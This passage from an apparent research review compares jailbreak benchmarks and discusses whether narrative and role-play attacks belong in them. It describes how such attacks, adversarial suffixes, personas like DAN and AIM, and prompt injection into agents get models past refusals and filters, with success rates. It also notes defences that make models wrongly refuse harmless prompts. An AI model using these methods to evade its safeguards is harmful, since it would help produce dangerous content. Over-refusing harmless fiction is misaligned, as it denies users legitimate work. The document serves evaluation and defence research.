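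The difference between the two pairs of models is hard to attribute to the judge. FAR.AI also ran the first stage for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which should have made them easier to jailbreak than at the high setting it used for Grok and Gemini. But the result holds only for static attacks, and FAR.AI expects methods that adapt to the target to do better against the strongest models.

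### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Readers cannot tell from FAR.AI's numbers whether a model resists jailbreaks by refusing everything. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that takes this into account. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a weighted average of a model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusal.

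The index draws on five evaluations. Four are adapted from public benchmarks: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and plans to add more sophisticated ones in later versions. Two models can get the same total score even if one is better at resisting attacks and the other is better at answering harmless questions, so anyone interested in jailbreaks needs the separate AA-Safety-Adversarial result.

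The company limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response. This makes refusal easier to score. But a refusal rate does not measure the quality of harmful help, which FAR.AI's rubrics assess, because a model can comply but give a vague or useless answer.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, where filters can block a request before or after the model processes it. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, because an attacker who downloads the weights can do the same. Both setups are realistic, but a proprietary model's lead over an open-weight one may come from its filters, so the lead does not show that the model itself refuses more reliably.

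### Gray Swan's tracker

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to block them. The US standards agency NIST says a key challenge is that security evaluations must keep evolving, since real attackers constantly look for new methods and adapt them to particular targets. To keep evaluations current, it recommends competitions in which people attack real models.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the results of 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Two of them measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks come from public competitions; the company has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the items or rerun the test, both of which JailbreakBench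 was designed to allow.

The published number is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. Each of the two benchmarks covers 54 models. The newest reports with jailbreak results, from November 2026, give these figures:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 percent | 6.2 percent |

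A rate of 1.4 percent is about one successful attack in 70 attempts, which is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try more than once. The benchmarks include single-message and multi-message attacks, and the headline figure covers both. Competitors write their own attacks, so the share that use stories or assigned characters presumably depends on what they found effective, whereas the designers of the other benchmarks set that share in advance.

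The competitions report their own break rates. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent. Alongside these results, Gray Swan publishes totals of 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 percent of messages. Only 1,179 participants broke a model, averaging about 133 breaks each. The 2.8 percent therefore combines a minority who succeeded often with a majority who never succeeded, and does not describe a typical attacker in either group.

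### The benchmarks side by side

Of the six benchmarks, only the two from 2024 report separate results for role-play templates and suffixes. The four newer benchmarks have headline numbers that combine narrative attacks with other kinds of attack or with plain requests. In a report on 15 models, Cisco recommends that organisations publish an attack success rate for each family of attack with every model release. Only specialised tests, such as the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark by Galisai and colleagues, give a figure for stories and literary forms alone.

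| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Attacks | Target | What the judge decides | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 | 18 methods, including hand-written role-play and suffix searches | 33 models and defences | Whether the response carries out the harmful request | ASR for each attack and target |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100, plus 100 harmless ones | Suffixes, model-written prompts and a role-play template, all public | Models with and without added defences | Whether the response gives the harmful content | ASR for each attack and target |
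| MLCommons 0.5 (October 2025) | 1,200 in twelve hazards | Templates, including role-play, and encodings; no suffix searches | 39 unnamed open-weight text models | Whether the response is unsafe | Resilience gap and grades |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) | 360 in five domains | Combinations of static techniques, including narrative ones; no suffix searches | Named commercial models with their developers' safeguards | Whether the response is compliant, relevant and harmful enough | Number of universal jailbreaks and cost of finding one |
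| Artificial Analysis (December 2026) | Widely condemned harms, with harmless counterparts | Common adversarial techniques, in one of five evaluations | Commercial models through their developers' services; open-weight models without filters | Whether the model refuses | Weighted average of refusal and compliance |
| Gray Swan (figures from November 2026) | Private items on chemical and biological weapons | Jailbreaks from public competitions, in one or several messages | 54 models | Whether the safeguards break | Chance of a break within one attempt |

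## Whether narrative attacks belong in a standard benchmark

Most current benchmarks include narrative attacks in some form but do not score them separately. There are three arguments for including them. First, anyone who can use a chatbot can try one. Second, a model that learned to refuse blunt requests may answer the same requests inside a story, so a test on plain requests would make it look safer than it is. Third, a benchmark that relied on adversarial suffixes might be testing an attack that a simple filter can stop. Each argument is partly right but needs qualifying.

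### Who can carry out a narrative attack

Unlike a suffix search, a narrative attack needs no programming and no access to a model's weights. Attacks in ordinary language can also be quicker to generate automatically. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes attacks in ordinary language and revises them based on the target's responses. They tested prompt injection, hiding instructions in material read by AI agents that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. This differs from jailbreaking, but the search methods come from jailbreak research. A GCG search for one task took about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while TAP took about 0.6 hours.

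The attacker no longer has to write well, either. Galisai and colleagues used a language model with a standard set of instructions to do all the rewriting for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark.

It is less clear how often skilled attackers choose stories. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert red teams and published research. Nineteen use ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes. The researchers chose these jailbreaks for breadth, so the counts don't measure how common each technique is. Still, they suggest that people who attack well-defended systems don't rely mainly on fiction. Ease of use is therefore a good reason to include narrative attacks in a benchmark whose threat model is an ordinary user, but a weaker reason if the threat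 model is an expert.

### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which Galisai and colleagues released in April 2026, is the largest test of whether models still refuse harmful requests rewritten in a literary style. It rewrites harmful requests from AILuminate in five frames, keeping each request's goal and hazard label. The frames are a cyberpunk story, a stream-of-consciousness memoir, a theological dispute, dense bureaucratic prose, and a text that scatters the request in fragments. Each frame includes a scholarly task, such as analysing the story's structure or resolving the dispute. The benchmark has 7,047 items and covers 15 kinds of harm. The attacker sends one message and does not adapt it to the target model.

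The ASR was 3.84 percent for the plain requests. For the rewritten requests, it ranged from 36.8 percent for the memoir to 64.7 percent for the theological dispute. Galisai and colleagues report a combined ASR for the rewritten requests of 55.14 percent in their results but 55.75 percent in their abstract, which is 51.3 or 51.9 points above the plain requests. They also list GPT-5.4 nano among their 31 models, but their results show MiniMax M2.7 instead. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

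The attacks succeeded at similar rates across several kinds of harm. Rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had an ASR of 57.5 percent, and those about cyber offence and harmful manipulation were within three percentage points of that. ASR varied far more between models, from 9.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

Comparing two developers gives the best argument for including such attacks. Anthropic's three models had a combined ASR of 16.7 percent on the rewritten requests, about 14 points above their rate on the plain ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had an ASR of 74.1 percent, 72.5 points above its plain rate. The plain rates were therefore roughly 3 percent for Anthropic and 2 percent for Moonshot, so someone who tested only plain requests would have found the two about equally safe, or Moonshot's model slightly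 safer.

However, the 55 percent figure does not measure how often stories succeed, because only two of the five frames, the cyberpunk tale and the memoir, are clearly narratives. The memoir was the least effective frame. The most effective, the theological dispute, is closer to an essay question.

Galisai and colleagues also never tested a frame without its scholarly task, so much of the effect may come from the task. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split role-play prompts into a character, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination on four open-weight models. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the character to both raised it by only 12.4. Their prompts were much simpler than the humanities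 frames, but the results show that the instructions in a role-play prompt can matter more than the character.

The choice of judges also weakens the result. All three judges (DeepSeek V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5) were also targets, and DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the requests as well. A majority vote limits the influence of any one judge, but DeepSeek V3.2's tendencies could have affected the prompts, the answers and the scores.

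The judges saw the responses without the requests and were told to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, which probably widened the gap. A long essay on a theological dispute leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal of a plain request. Doubtful cases seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points, but its exact size is less certain than its existence.

The benchmark shows that refusals transfer poorly to unfamiliar writing. It has no suffix condition, so it can't show whether suffix attacks would have done better or worse on the same requests and models.

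### Why a refusal fails to carry over

Galisai and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on surface form, refusing wording that resembles known dangerous requests but losing track of the intent when the wording changes. Chowdhury and colleagues found something different inside the models they studied.

Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in four role-play prompts. Averaged over these prompts, role-play reduced refusal of the harmful requests from 41.0–99.4 percent, depending on the model and dataset, to 0–10.4 percent. They also compared the models' internal activity for the two requests in each pair. While the model processed the request, the difference between harmful and harmless kept 75 to 80 percent of its usual strength, even when the model went on to comply. At the start of the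 reply, 9 to 14 percent remained when the model complied and 26 to 30 percent when it refused.

In these cases the model seems to have detected the harm without acting on it. However, the role-play prompts stated the request openly, while the humanities frames conceal it, so each account could be right about its own kind of attack. The four models in the main role-play experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, although the researchers also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For three of the four, the main comparison removed a short standing instruction when it added the role-play, and that removal may have contributed to the drop.

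Under either explanation, a benchmark's low ASR on plain requests is weak evidence about the ASR on disguised ones. The fixes differ, however. If a model fails to notice the harm, a developer could train it on more varied wording, but this might do little for a model that notices the harm and answers anyway.

### What filters catch

The claim that filters easily stop suffixes rests largely on *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *JailbreakRadar* tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then repeated the tests with eight defences. Prompt Guard is a small model that Meta trained to detect attacks. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The table gives the ASR in percent for five of the attacks.

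| Attack | Source of the prompt | No defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Popular hand-written role-play | 62 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| LAA | Hand-written jailbreak with a suffix found by search | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| GCG | Suffix found by search | 57 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| PAIR | Language model that revises its prompt after each reply | 64 | 56 | 64 | 16 |
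| TAP | Language model that explores several revisions at once | 65 | 59 | 65 | 19 |

LAA had the highest ASR of all 17 attacks, and Prompt Guard cut it from 87 percent to zero. Prompt Guard seems to have recognised LAA by its hand-written part rather than its suffix, which weakens the result as support for the claim. Prompt Guard also cut AIM's ASR to zero, and AIM contains no suffix. The perplexity filter, which is good at catching gibberish, cut GCG from 57 to 9 percent but had no effect on LAA.

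Chu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Attacks that start from a small set of human-written jailbreaks resemble one another and differ from normal messages, so a filter can learn to spot them. PAIR and TAP generate varied, natural prompts for each question, which are much harder to catch. The evidence therefore favours newly written text of any kind over meaningless strings and copied role-play templates.

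Some of the successes that remain after all eight defences, 16 percent for PAIR and 19 percent for TAP, may come from questions that needed no jailbreak. Even with no attack or defence, the models answered 42 percent of the questions, because the set includes topics such as political activity that many of them don't refuse. The GCG figures cover only the five open-weight models, since the attack needs access to the weights.

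### Objections to including narrative attacks

One objection to including narrative attacks is that informal collections of jailbreaks already contain too much role-play, which Maple and colleagues warn can lead to overfitting to familiar attacks. The warning is sound, but it concerns role-play's share of the total, and part of their remedy is to report results by type of attack. If each type has its own score, extra role-play items make the role-play score more precise without changing the others.

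A more serious objection is that fixed stories can stop working on newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three famous personas, including DAN and AIM, on models of different ages, with five tries for each of 100 harmful requests. The personas succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, but on only 0 to 1 percent against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Requests without a persona succeeded more often on those two models, at 7 percent on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4, probably because the developers had trained the models to recognize and refuse the famous personas. Luo and Han dropped personas from the rest of their study.

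Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3, which answered 39 percent of their questions when asked plainly and at most 2 percent inside the human-written templates. A benchmark that used these templates would give the model an excellent score for recognising old prompts. The measured attack effect would be negative, because the templates reduced the share of questions answered, and readers could easily mistake this for strong security.

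An old template can still work, though, and the personas seem to do poorly because they are famous. Luo and Han found that a less famous fixed template, which hides the request in a structured format, succeeded on 98 percent of requests against GPT-4o and 60 percent against Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 tries per request.

Tests on newer models show how much fresh wording matters. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1 for some attacks. He counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful.

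| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings, including role-play | 0.17 percent | 0.04 percent | Not tested |
| One newly written persuasive version of each request | 3.00 percent | 0.42 percent | 7.63 percent |
| TAP, with revision after each reply | 8.52 percent | 5.02 percent | 8.75 percent |

The newly written versions succeeded more than ten times as often as the fixed attacks on both models tested with the fixed attacks. The new versions use appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical cases, so the difference does not measure the effect of fiction alone. Franco describes the remaining weakness as contextual rather than lexical, because the attacks that still work change the apparent purpose of a request and leave its language readable. The natural way to keep a benchmark from going stale is therefore to write new items for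 each release, but this makes scores harder to compare over time.

New items raise another objection, which is that a narrative attack's strength depends on its writer. When *RedDarwin* (2026) revised its role-play attacks, the average ASR on a DeepSeek model rose from 41.3 to 81.0 percent. When Hofer and colleagues changed the model that wrote their reusable TAP attacks from GPT-5-mini to the stronger GPT-5, the success rate rose from 10.7 to 45.2 percent against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 0.4 to 4.7 percent against GPT-5.

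A low score could therefore mean a strong target or a weak writer. Benchmark designers can limit the problem by using the same writer, instructions and number of revisions for every target, but this is difficult in practice. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write attacks, leaving 37 percent of the injections empty until the researchers changed the instructions. Franco switched to a stronger attacking model that had become available before he tested Fable 5.1, so part of Fable 5.1's higher rate may be due to the new attacker. He considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size.

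Suffix searches have the same weakness in a milder form. Their results depend on the computing budget and search settings, but designers can state these exactly, unlike the quality of a story.

The last objection is that fiction is a legitimate use of a language model. Novelists write about murder, and a model that refused every dark story would be useless to them but do very well on a narrative benchmark. Two studies provide some evidence of this trade-off. Chowdhury and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to cancel the effect of the fictional scenario. The models then refused more harmful requests, but in one setting refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Luo and Han found that, under two of their recommended combinations of defences, models refused 7 to 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts, having refused none of them before.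 The wrongly refused prompts included questions about fictional characters' credit card details.

A model can also improve its score by returning no text. Fable 5 returned some text for only 56.1 percent of the attacks in Franco's main comparison, against 91.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attacks that got a reply, the two models failed at nearly the same rate, 9.7 and 10.1 percent. Declining a harmful request is fine, so the missing replies don't count against Fable 5 by themselves. They would if the model failed to reply to harmless stories just as often, so a narrative benchmark needs harmless stories too.

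### What suffixes test that stories do not

A suffix search lets a tester control the attacker's effort. *Claudini* (2026) compares more than 30 search methods while holding the computing budget and suffix length constant. An AI agent then designs and tests new methods, which *Claudini* ranks by how probable they make the desired reply. A tester could use the same setup to measure how much computation it takes to break a model, but no comparable unit exists for the effort that goes into a story.

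Suffixes also represent a different threat. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can search directly on their copy for suffixes that work, for as long as their computing budget allows. A set of stories written in advance doesn't test the model against this kind of attacker.

Adversarial suffixes are informative because they give the model no reason to comply. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes transfer to requests or models they were not optimised for. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better when the plain request activated this direction weakly, when the suffix pushed the activity further away from it, and when the suffix caused larger shifts in other directions.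 Transfer was only weakly related to how similar the prompts were in meaning. A suffix can thus show that a model's refusal is fragile even when the request's apparent purpose has not changed.

Narrative attacks and adversarial suffixes may work through the same mechanism inside the model, since role-play, like suffixes, weakens the signal that leads to refusal. A shared mechanism would help a developer who wanted one defence against both. A benchmark would still be unable to substitute results on one for results on the other, because a model's vulnerability to each depends on its training and filters.

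### Whether suffixes still work

Whether narrative attacks belong in a standard benchmark depends on whether the attacker can run a search on the target model itself. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such searches on three open-weight models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.6 percent for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9 percent for a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3 percent, on a set of coding requests.

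Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models also come from different developers and had different safety training. Their search was also short, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step, while Hofer and colleagues used 800 steps and 256 candidates. An attacker who searches longer might therefore do better than 4 percent on GPT-OSS-20B.

On most commercial models, attackers have to rely on transfer instead, which worked well in 2023 but much less well since. Luo and Han tested GCG and three related suffix attacks with 15 tries per request. The suffixes added a little on GPT-4o, where they succeeded on 8 to 16 percent of requests, compared with 7 percent when the plain request was sent up to 15 times. They added nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, where the rates were 2 to 5 percent with suffixes and 5 percent without. On the older GPT-3.5, GCG still reached 99 percent.

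The exception was LAA, which Luo and Han call "Adaptive". It succeeded on 9 percent of requests against GPT-4o and 44 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. Because LAA combines a suffix with a hand-written jailbreak, the result can't be credited to the suffix. The four attacks without the hand-written text did no better than plain requests on the same model, which suggests that the text accounted for most of LAA's success.

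Results on agents are similar. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, then tried the successful ones on seven other models. Larger Qwen models followed the hidden instructions in 22 to 36 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in up to 7.7 percent, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in under 2 percent. The strings seem to exploit features that models from one family share and other families mostly lack.

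Much of the newest work on suffixes still tests old models. *SALSA* (November 2026) presents a program that generates suffixes without a new search for each request. The paper reports a 99 percent success rate on GPT-3.5 when the attacker can try 100 suffixes per request, and its other targets include Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o. These results are useful for comparing generators, but they give little indication of how the generators would do against a commercial model from 2026.

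Transferred suffixes thus look like a minor threat to recent commercial models, while direct search still works on small open-weight ones. There is little evidence for large open-weight models because few researchers have paid for long searches on them. Other attacks have also had weak results on commercial models. In pilot runs on the most advanced ones, Luo and Han found success rates near zero for the attacks they tried, so they chose older targets to get measurable results.

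### Four ways to handle narrative attacks

A benchmark's designers can exclude narrative attacks, pool them with other attacks, report them as a separate family, or leave them to a separate benchmark. This choice can affect which model looks safer. In an invented example, model A answers 40 percent of harmful requests when they are framed as a story and 5 percent when they carry a suffix, while model B has the opposite results.

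Suppose narrative attacks succeed 40 percent of the time against model A and 5 percent against model B, while other attacks succeed 5 percent of the time against A and 40 percent against B. A benchmark that excludes narrative attacks makes A look much safer. If it instead pools equal numbers of both kinds, each model has the same attack success rate of 22.5 percent. The benchmark has to report the two rates separately to show that the models have different weaknesses.

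| Choice | What it offers | Main drawback | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | A controlled test of suffixes, encodings or other chosen attacks | A model that fails on stories can get an excellent score | Studies of a particular filter or of attackers who hold the weights |
| Pool | One simple number | The number depends on the mix of attacks and hides differences between them | Tracking one fixed set of attacks over time |
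| Separate family | Scores for stories and other attacks on the same requests and models | Each family needs enough items for a reliable score | General-purpose benchmarks |
| Separate benchmark | Room to compare many kinds of narrative | No comparison with other attacks unless the tests share requests, targets and judges | Research on literary and fictional disguises |

For a general-purpose benchmark, the best choice is to include narrative attacks as a separate family. Excluding them would leave out an attack that anyone can attempt and whose success can't be predicted from results on plain requests. Pooling them with other attacks would repeat the problem that Maple and colleagues identified, in which a change in the mix of attacks looks like a change in the models. A separate benchmark can cover narrative attacks in more detail, as the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark does with its five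 frames, but it can't show how they compare with suffix attacks unless it includes both.

Scoring each attack family separately requires more test items. If 10 of 100 narrative items succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. With 100 successes in 1,000 items, it runs from about 8 to 12 percent. Dividing 1,000 items among ten families would make each family's score much less precise than the overall score, so a small benchmark works better with a few broad families.

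The narrative family should have at least two parts, one for well-known templates and one for newly written stories, because a single score would mix prompts that some models refuse immediately with prompts they have never seen. The stories and the suffixes should be tested with the same harmful requests, number of attempts and judge, since changing the judge can reverse which appears stronger. If the designers also want an overall score, they can publish the weight of each family so that readers can recalculate the score for the attackers that concern them.

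## Writing narrative test items that keep the request unchanged

Testing stories and suffixes on the same harmful requests is difficult because a suffix leaves the request unchanged, while someone writing a story can leave out, soften or add to the request without noticing. Preparing narrative items therefore takes five steps: choosing the requests, checking that answering each one would break a stated rule, writing several stories for each, checking that each story keeps the request unchanged, and writing harmless versions of the same stories.

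### Choosing requests that are really harmful

The 160 questions that Chu and colleagues used in *JailbreakRadar* show what happens when the first two steps go wrong. The questions cover 16 categories of use that large providers' policies forbid. With no attack, between 31 percent (on Llama 2 7B) and 52 percent (on Vicuna 7B) of the questions counted as successes, and the rate reached 80 to 94 percent in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found many harmless. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy plausibly forbids, yet an answer counts as a successful attack.

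Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten questions on political activity against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Much of the problem was phrasing. Many of the questions ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign scripts, so a model can answer yes without writing any. One question never mentions politics, and Llama 3 answered it as a marketing question. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

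A better request tells the model to do a specific forbidden thing. For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues also filtered requests by running about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 systems and keeping those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by the number of systems that responded safely and took the top 75 for each hazard. Two reviewers then chose 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform, for a total of 264.

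This procedure finds requests that most systems handle safely but some will answer, so an attack has a refusal to overcome. Its weak point is the automated judge that decided which responses were unsafe. The human reading matters because two mistaken flags out of twelve would let a harmless prompt through.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead kept only the requests that a model refused when asked plainly, selecting them separately for each model. That suits a study of how role-play reverses a refusal, but in a benchmark it would give each model a different test. It could also exaggerate the attack's effect. A model's answers vary between runs, so it might answer some of those requests if asked plainly again, but the benchmark would attribute those answers to the story.

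### Checking the rule against the story

For each request, the designer should write down the rule and what a response would have to contain to break it. This can rule out whole categories of request. Maple and colleagues dropped specialised advice, such as medical and legal questions, because the MLCommons standard allows a full answer if it includes a disclaimer, and an attacker who uses a jailbreak is unlikely to care if the disclaimer is missing.

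The designer then has to check the rule again for the finished story, because some rules treat fiction differently. The rules for Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, retired in January 2025, allowed a fictional scene of harassment if the user asked for one and the response at least implicitly condemned the behaviour, for instance by giving it to an obvious villain. A fictional crime still counted as harmful if the text had enough detail for somebody to carry it out.

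Under such rules, a request for hateful speech may become permissible when it is moved into a story, but a request for usable instructions does not. Requests for instructions are therefore easier to turn into sound narrative items. When the text itself is harmful, as with hate or defamation, the story may change what the rule requires.

### Writing several stories for each request

MLCommons (2026) listed lessons from building its attacks when it introduced version 0.7 of its method. Designers should use code that others can audit, document the settings, and make each transformation deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same prompt. They should also produce several variants of each kind of attack and record how they chose among them. The full paper by Maple and colleagues adds that designers should check the generated prompts manually and keep the models that write attacks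 separate from those under test.

Encodings meet most of these demands easily. A program encodes a request the same way every time, and another program can decode the result to confirm that the request hasn't changed. A suffix may come from a long and partly random search, but the prompt still contains the original request, so a simple text comparison can confirm that it is unchanged.

No program can reliably recover the original request from a story. A language model given the same instructions twice will often write two different stories, and its provider may later change or withdraw the model. Fixed settings record how the model wrote the stories but don't guarantee that anyone can reproduce them, so the designer has to save the finished text.

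Variants also matter more for stories, because a single weak story can make a vulnerable model look safe. Three or four stories per request, with different settings and plots, test the model more fairly. Designers should set the rule for choosing stories before anyone sees the results. A designer who writes ten stories and keeps the most successful one is measuring the best of ten, which is legitimate if the designer reports it that way.

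For Version 1.0, Maple and colleagues similarly tried different attack settings on about 15 development prompts, kept the settings with the highest success rates, and left those prompts out of the scored test. When a transformation was invalid or incomplete, they replaced it with a prompt made by a different attack from the same category, which slightly changes the mix of attacks. For narrative items, a new story for the same request would be a better replacement.

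### Keeping attack writers away from the targets

A writer who refines an attack against one model may end up exploiting weaknesses that other models don't share. If a test contains many such attacks, that model can rank below other models that are no safer.

Scale AI's leaderboard, which covered models from 2024, shows how hard it is to avoid tailoring prompts to particular models, even with care. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote its 1,000 prompts, including fictional ones, and 91.5 percent were not aimed at any particular model. They practised on three commercial systems that were not on the leaderboard, and Scale AI excluded the 212 practice prompts. The person who selected the final prompts had not written any of them or seen any model's responses.

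But the red-teamers had trained mainly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the last two were on the leaderboard. Scale AI acknowledged that this could make these models look less robust, because the red-teamers might know their weaknesses, or more robust, because the developers might already have trained them on similar attacks.

The top six scores were close enough for a small bias to matter. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 serious violations in 1,000 prompts, Claude 3 Opus third with 13, and GPT-4 Turbo sixth with 20. Scale AI does not explain how its team wrote the remaining 8.5 percent of prompts, about 85. If a dozen of these exploited a weakness specific to one model, they could have changed the order of the top six. A dozen prompts could hardly explain the result for GPT-4o, which came last with 67 violations.

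MLCommons bars any model that helped to write or tune attacks from being a target, but it broke this rule once in version 1.0. Qwen 2.5 7B generated the prompts for one attack and was also one of the eight targets. Maple and colleagues noticed only after the test and kept both the attack and the model. They calculate that removing the attack would lower the model's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of its safe rate. For example, if the model responded unsafely 40 percent of the time, that rate would fall by at most six percentage points. They say the model's grade would not change.

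That limit covers only the one attack. The researchers also used Qwen 2.5 7B and two other models to tune the settings of all the attacks, so the total bias could be larger. The other two, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, have newer relatives among the targets. Any bias against those relatives was probably small, since Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

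*Jailbreak Distillation* generates and selects prompts using a small set of development models, then gives the same prompts to 13 other models. This arrangement is cleaner because the prompts weren't selected using any of the models being tested. They are unusually effective by design, though, so the resulting rates don't describe a typical attack.

### Checking that the request survived

Suppose the lemonade story ends with one stallholder asking the other why lemonade sells so well in summer. The topic is unchanged, but the request for the method is gone. *HarmTransform* (2025) warns that rewriting can make a request so indirect that human annotators can't tell it from harmless text. It recommends excluding such items and scores a dataset by the share of items that keep the harmful intent.

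Leaving in stories that have lost the original request can distort the ASR in either direction. In an invented example, 20 of 100 stories have lost the request, and 30 of the other 80 succeed. The ASR is 37.5 percent without the 20 faulty stories. With them, it is 30 percent if the judge correctly scores the harmless replies as failures, and 50 percent if it scores them all as successes.

How many stories pass depends on how strict the check is. *DARWIN* (2026) instructs a language model not to accept a shared topic, a general discussion of the subject, or advice on preventing the harm as a match. The model must also reject partial or ambiguous cases, and it must not use the original request to fill in an intent that the disguised prompt lacks. *LatentBreak* (2025) is more lenient and accepts a rewrite if someone could reasonably argue that both prompts would lead to similar outcomes. A story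 that asks what goes into lemonade but not how to make it would probably pass the lenient check and fail the strict one.

The strict rule suits a benchmark better, but it favours stories that state the request openly, which may be easier for models to refuse. Designers should therefore publish the wording of the check and the number of stories it rejected.

A yes-or-no check can also miss additions to the request. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, rates rewritten instructions from 0 to 100. An identical goal scores 100, a change to a minor constraint or subtask scores 75, and adding or removing a significant secondary goal scores 50. A scale like this would help with stories, because writing a plot around a request can easily add demands to it.

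*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) tests whether a disguised prompt preserves the original request, without telling the checker what that request was. GPT-4o reads the disguised prompt and picks the closest match from a list of 22 harmful requests. It was right 86.59 percent of the time, compared with about 4.5 percent for guessing. But each request on the list represents a different category of harm, so GPT-4o could often have chosen correctly from the topic alone. The test would be stricter if the list included requests similar to the original, including a harmless one on the same topic.

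A sensible procedure is to run this harder version of the test and then have a person read every story that passes. If a story fails, the writer tries again with the same request. If no story works, the request should be removed from every condition, including the suffix test, so that all conditions cover the same requests.

### Adding harmless twins

Maple and colleagues point out that developers may train systems to recognise and reject the style of a jailbreak even when the content is harmless. Test writers can check for this with a harmless twin, which puts a harmless request into the same story. A model that refuses the twin is probably reacting to the story.

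Chowdhury and colleagues paired their harmful requests with harmless twins of this kind. They wrote each twin by hand, keeping the requested output format and removing only the harmful goal. For example, if explaining how to make lemonade were forbidden, "Explain how to serve lemonade" would be a suitable twin. The researchers also presented both requests without the role-play, which shows whether the role-play affects harmful and harmless requests differently.

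Twins could also help explain an odd result in version 1.0. Three of the five large systems gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when given plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have recognised the disguise or failed to understand it, or that the judge may have misread their responses. If a system also refuses the twins, it is probably reacting to the disguise. If its answers are confused, it probably can't follow the prompt. If it answers the twins properly, its refusals of the harmful versions look like real resistance.

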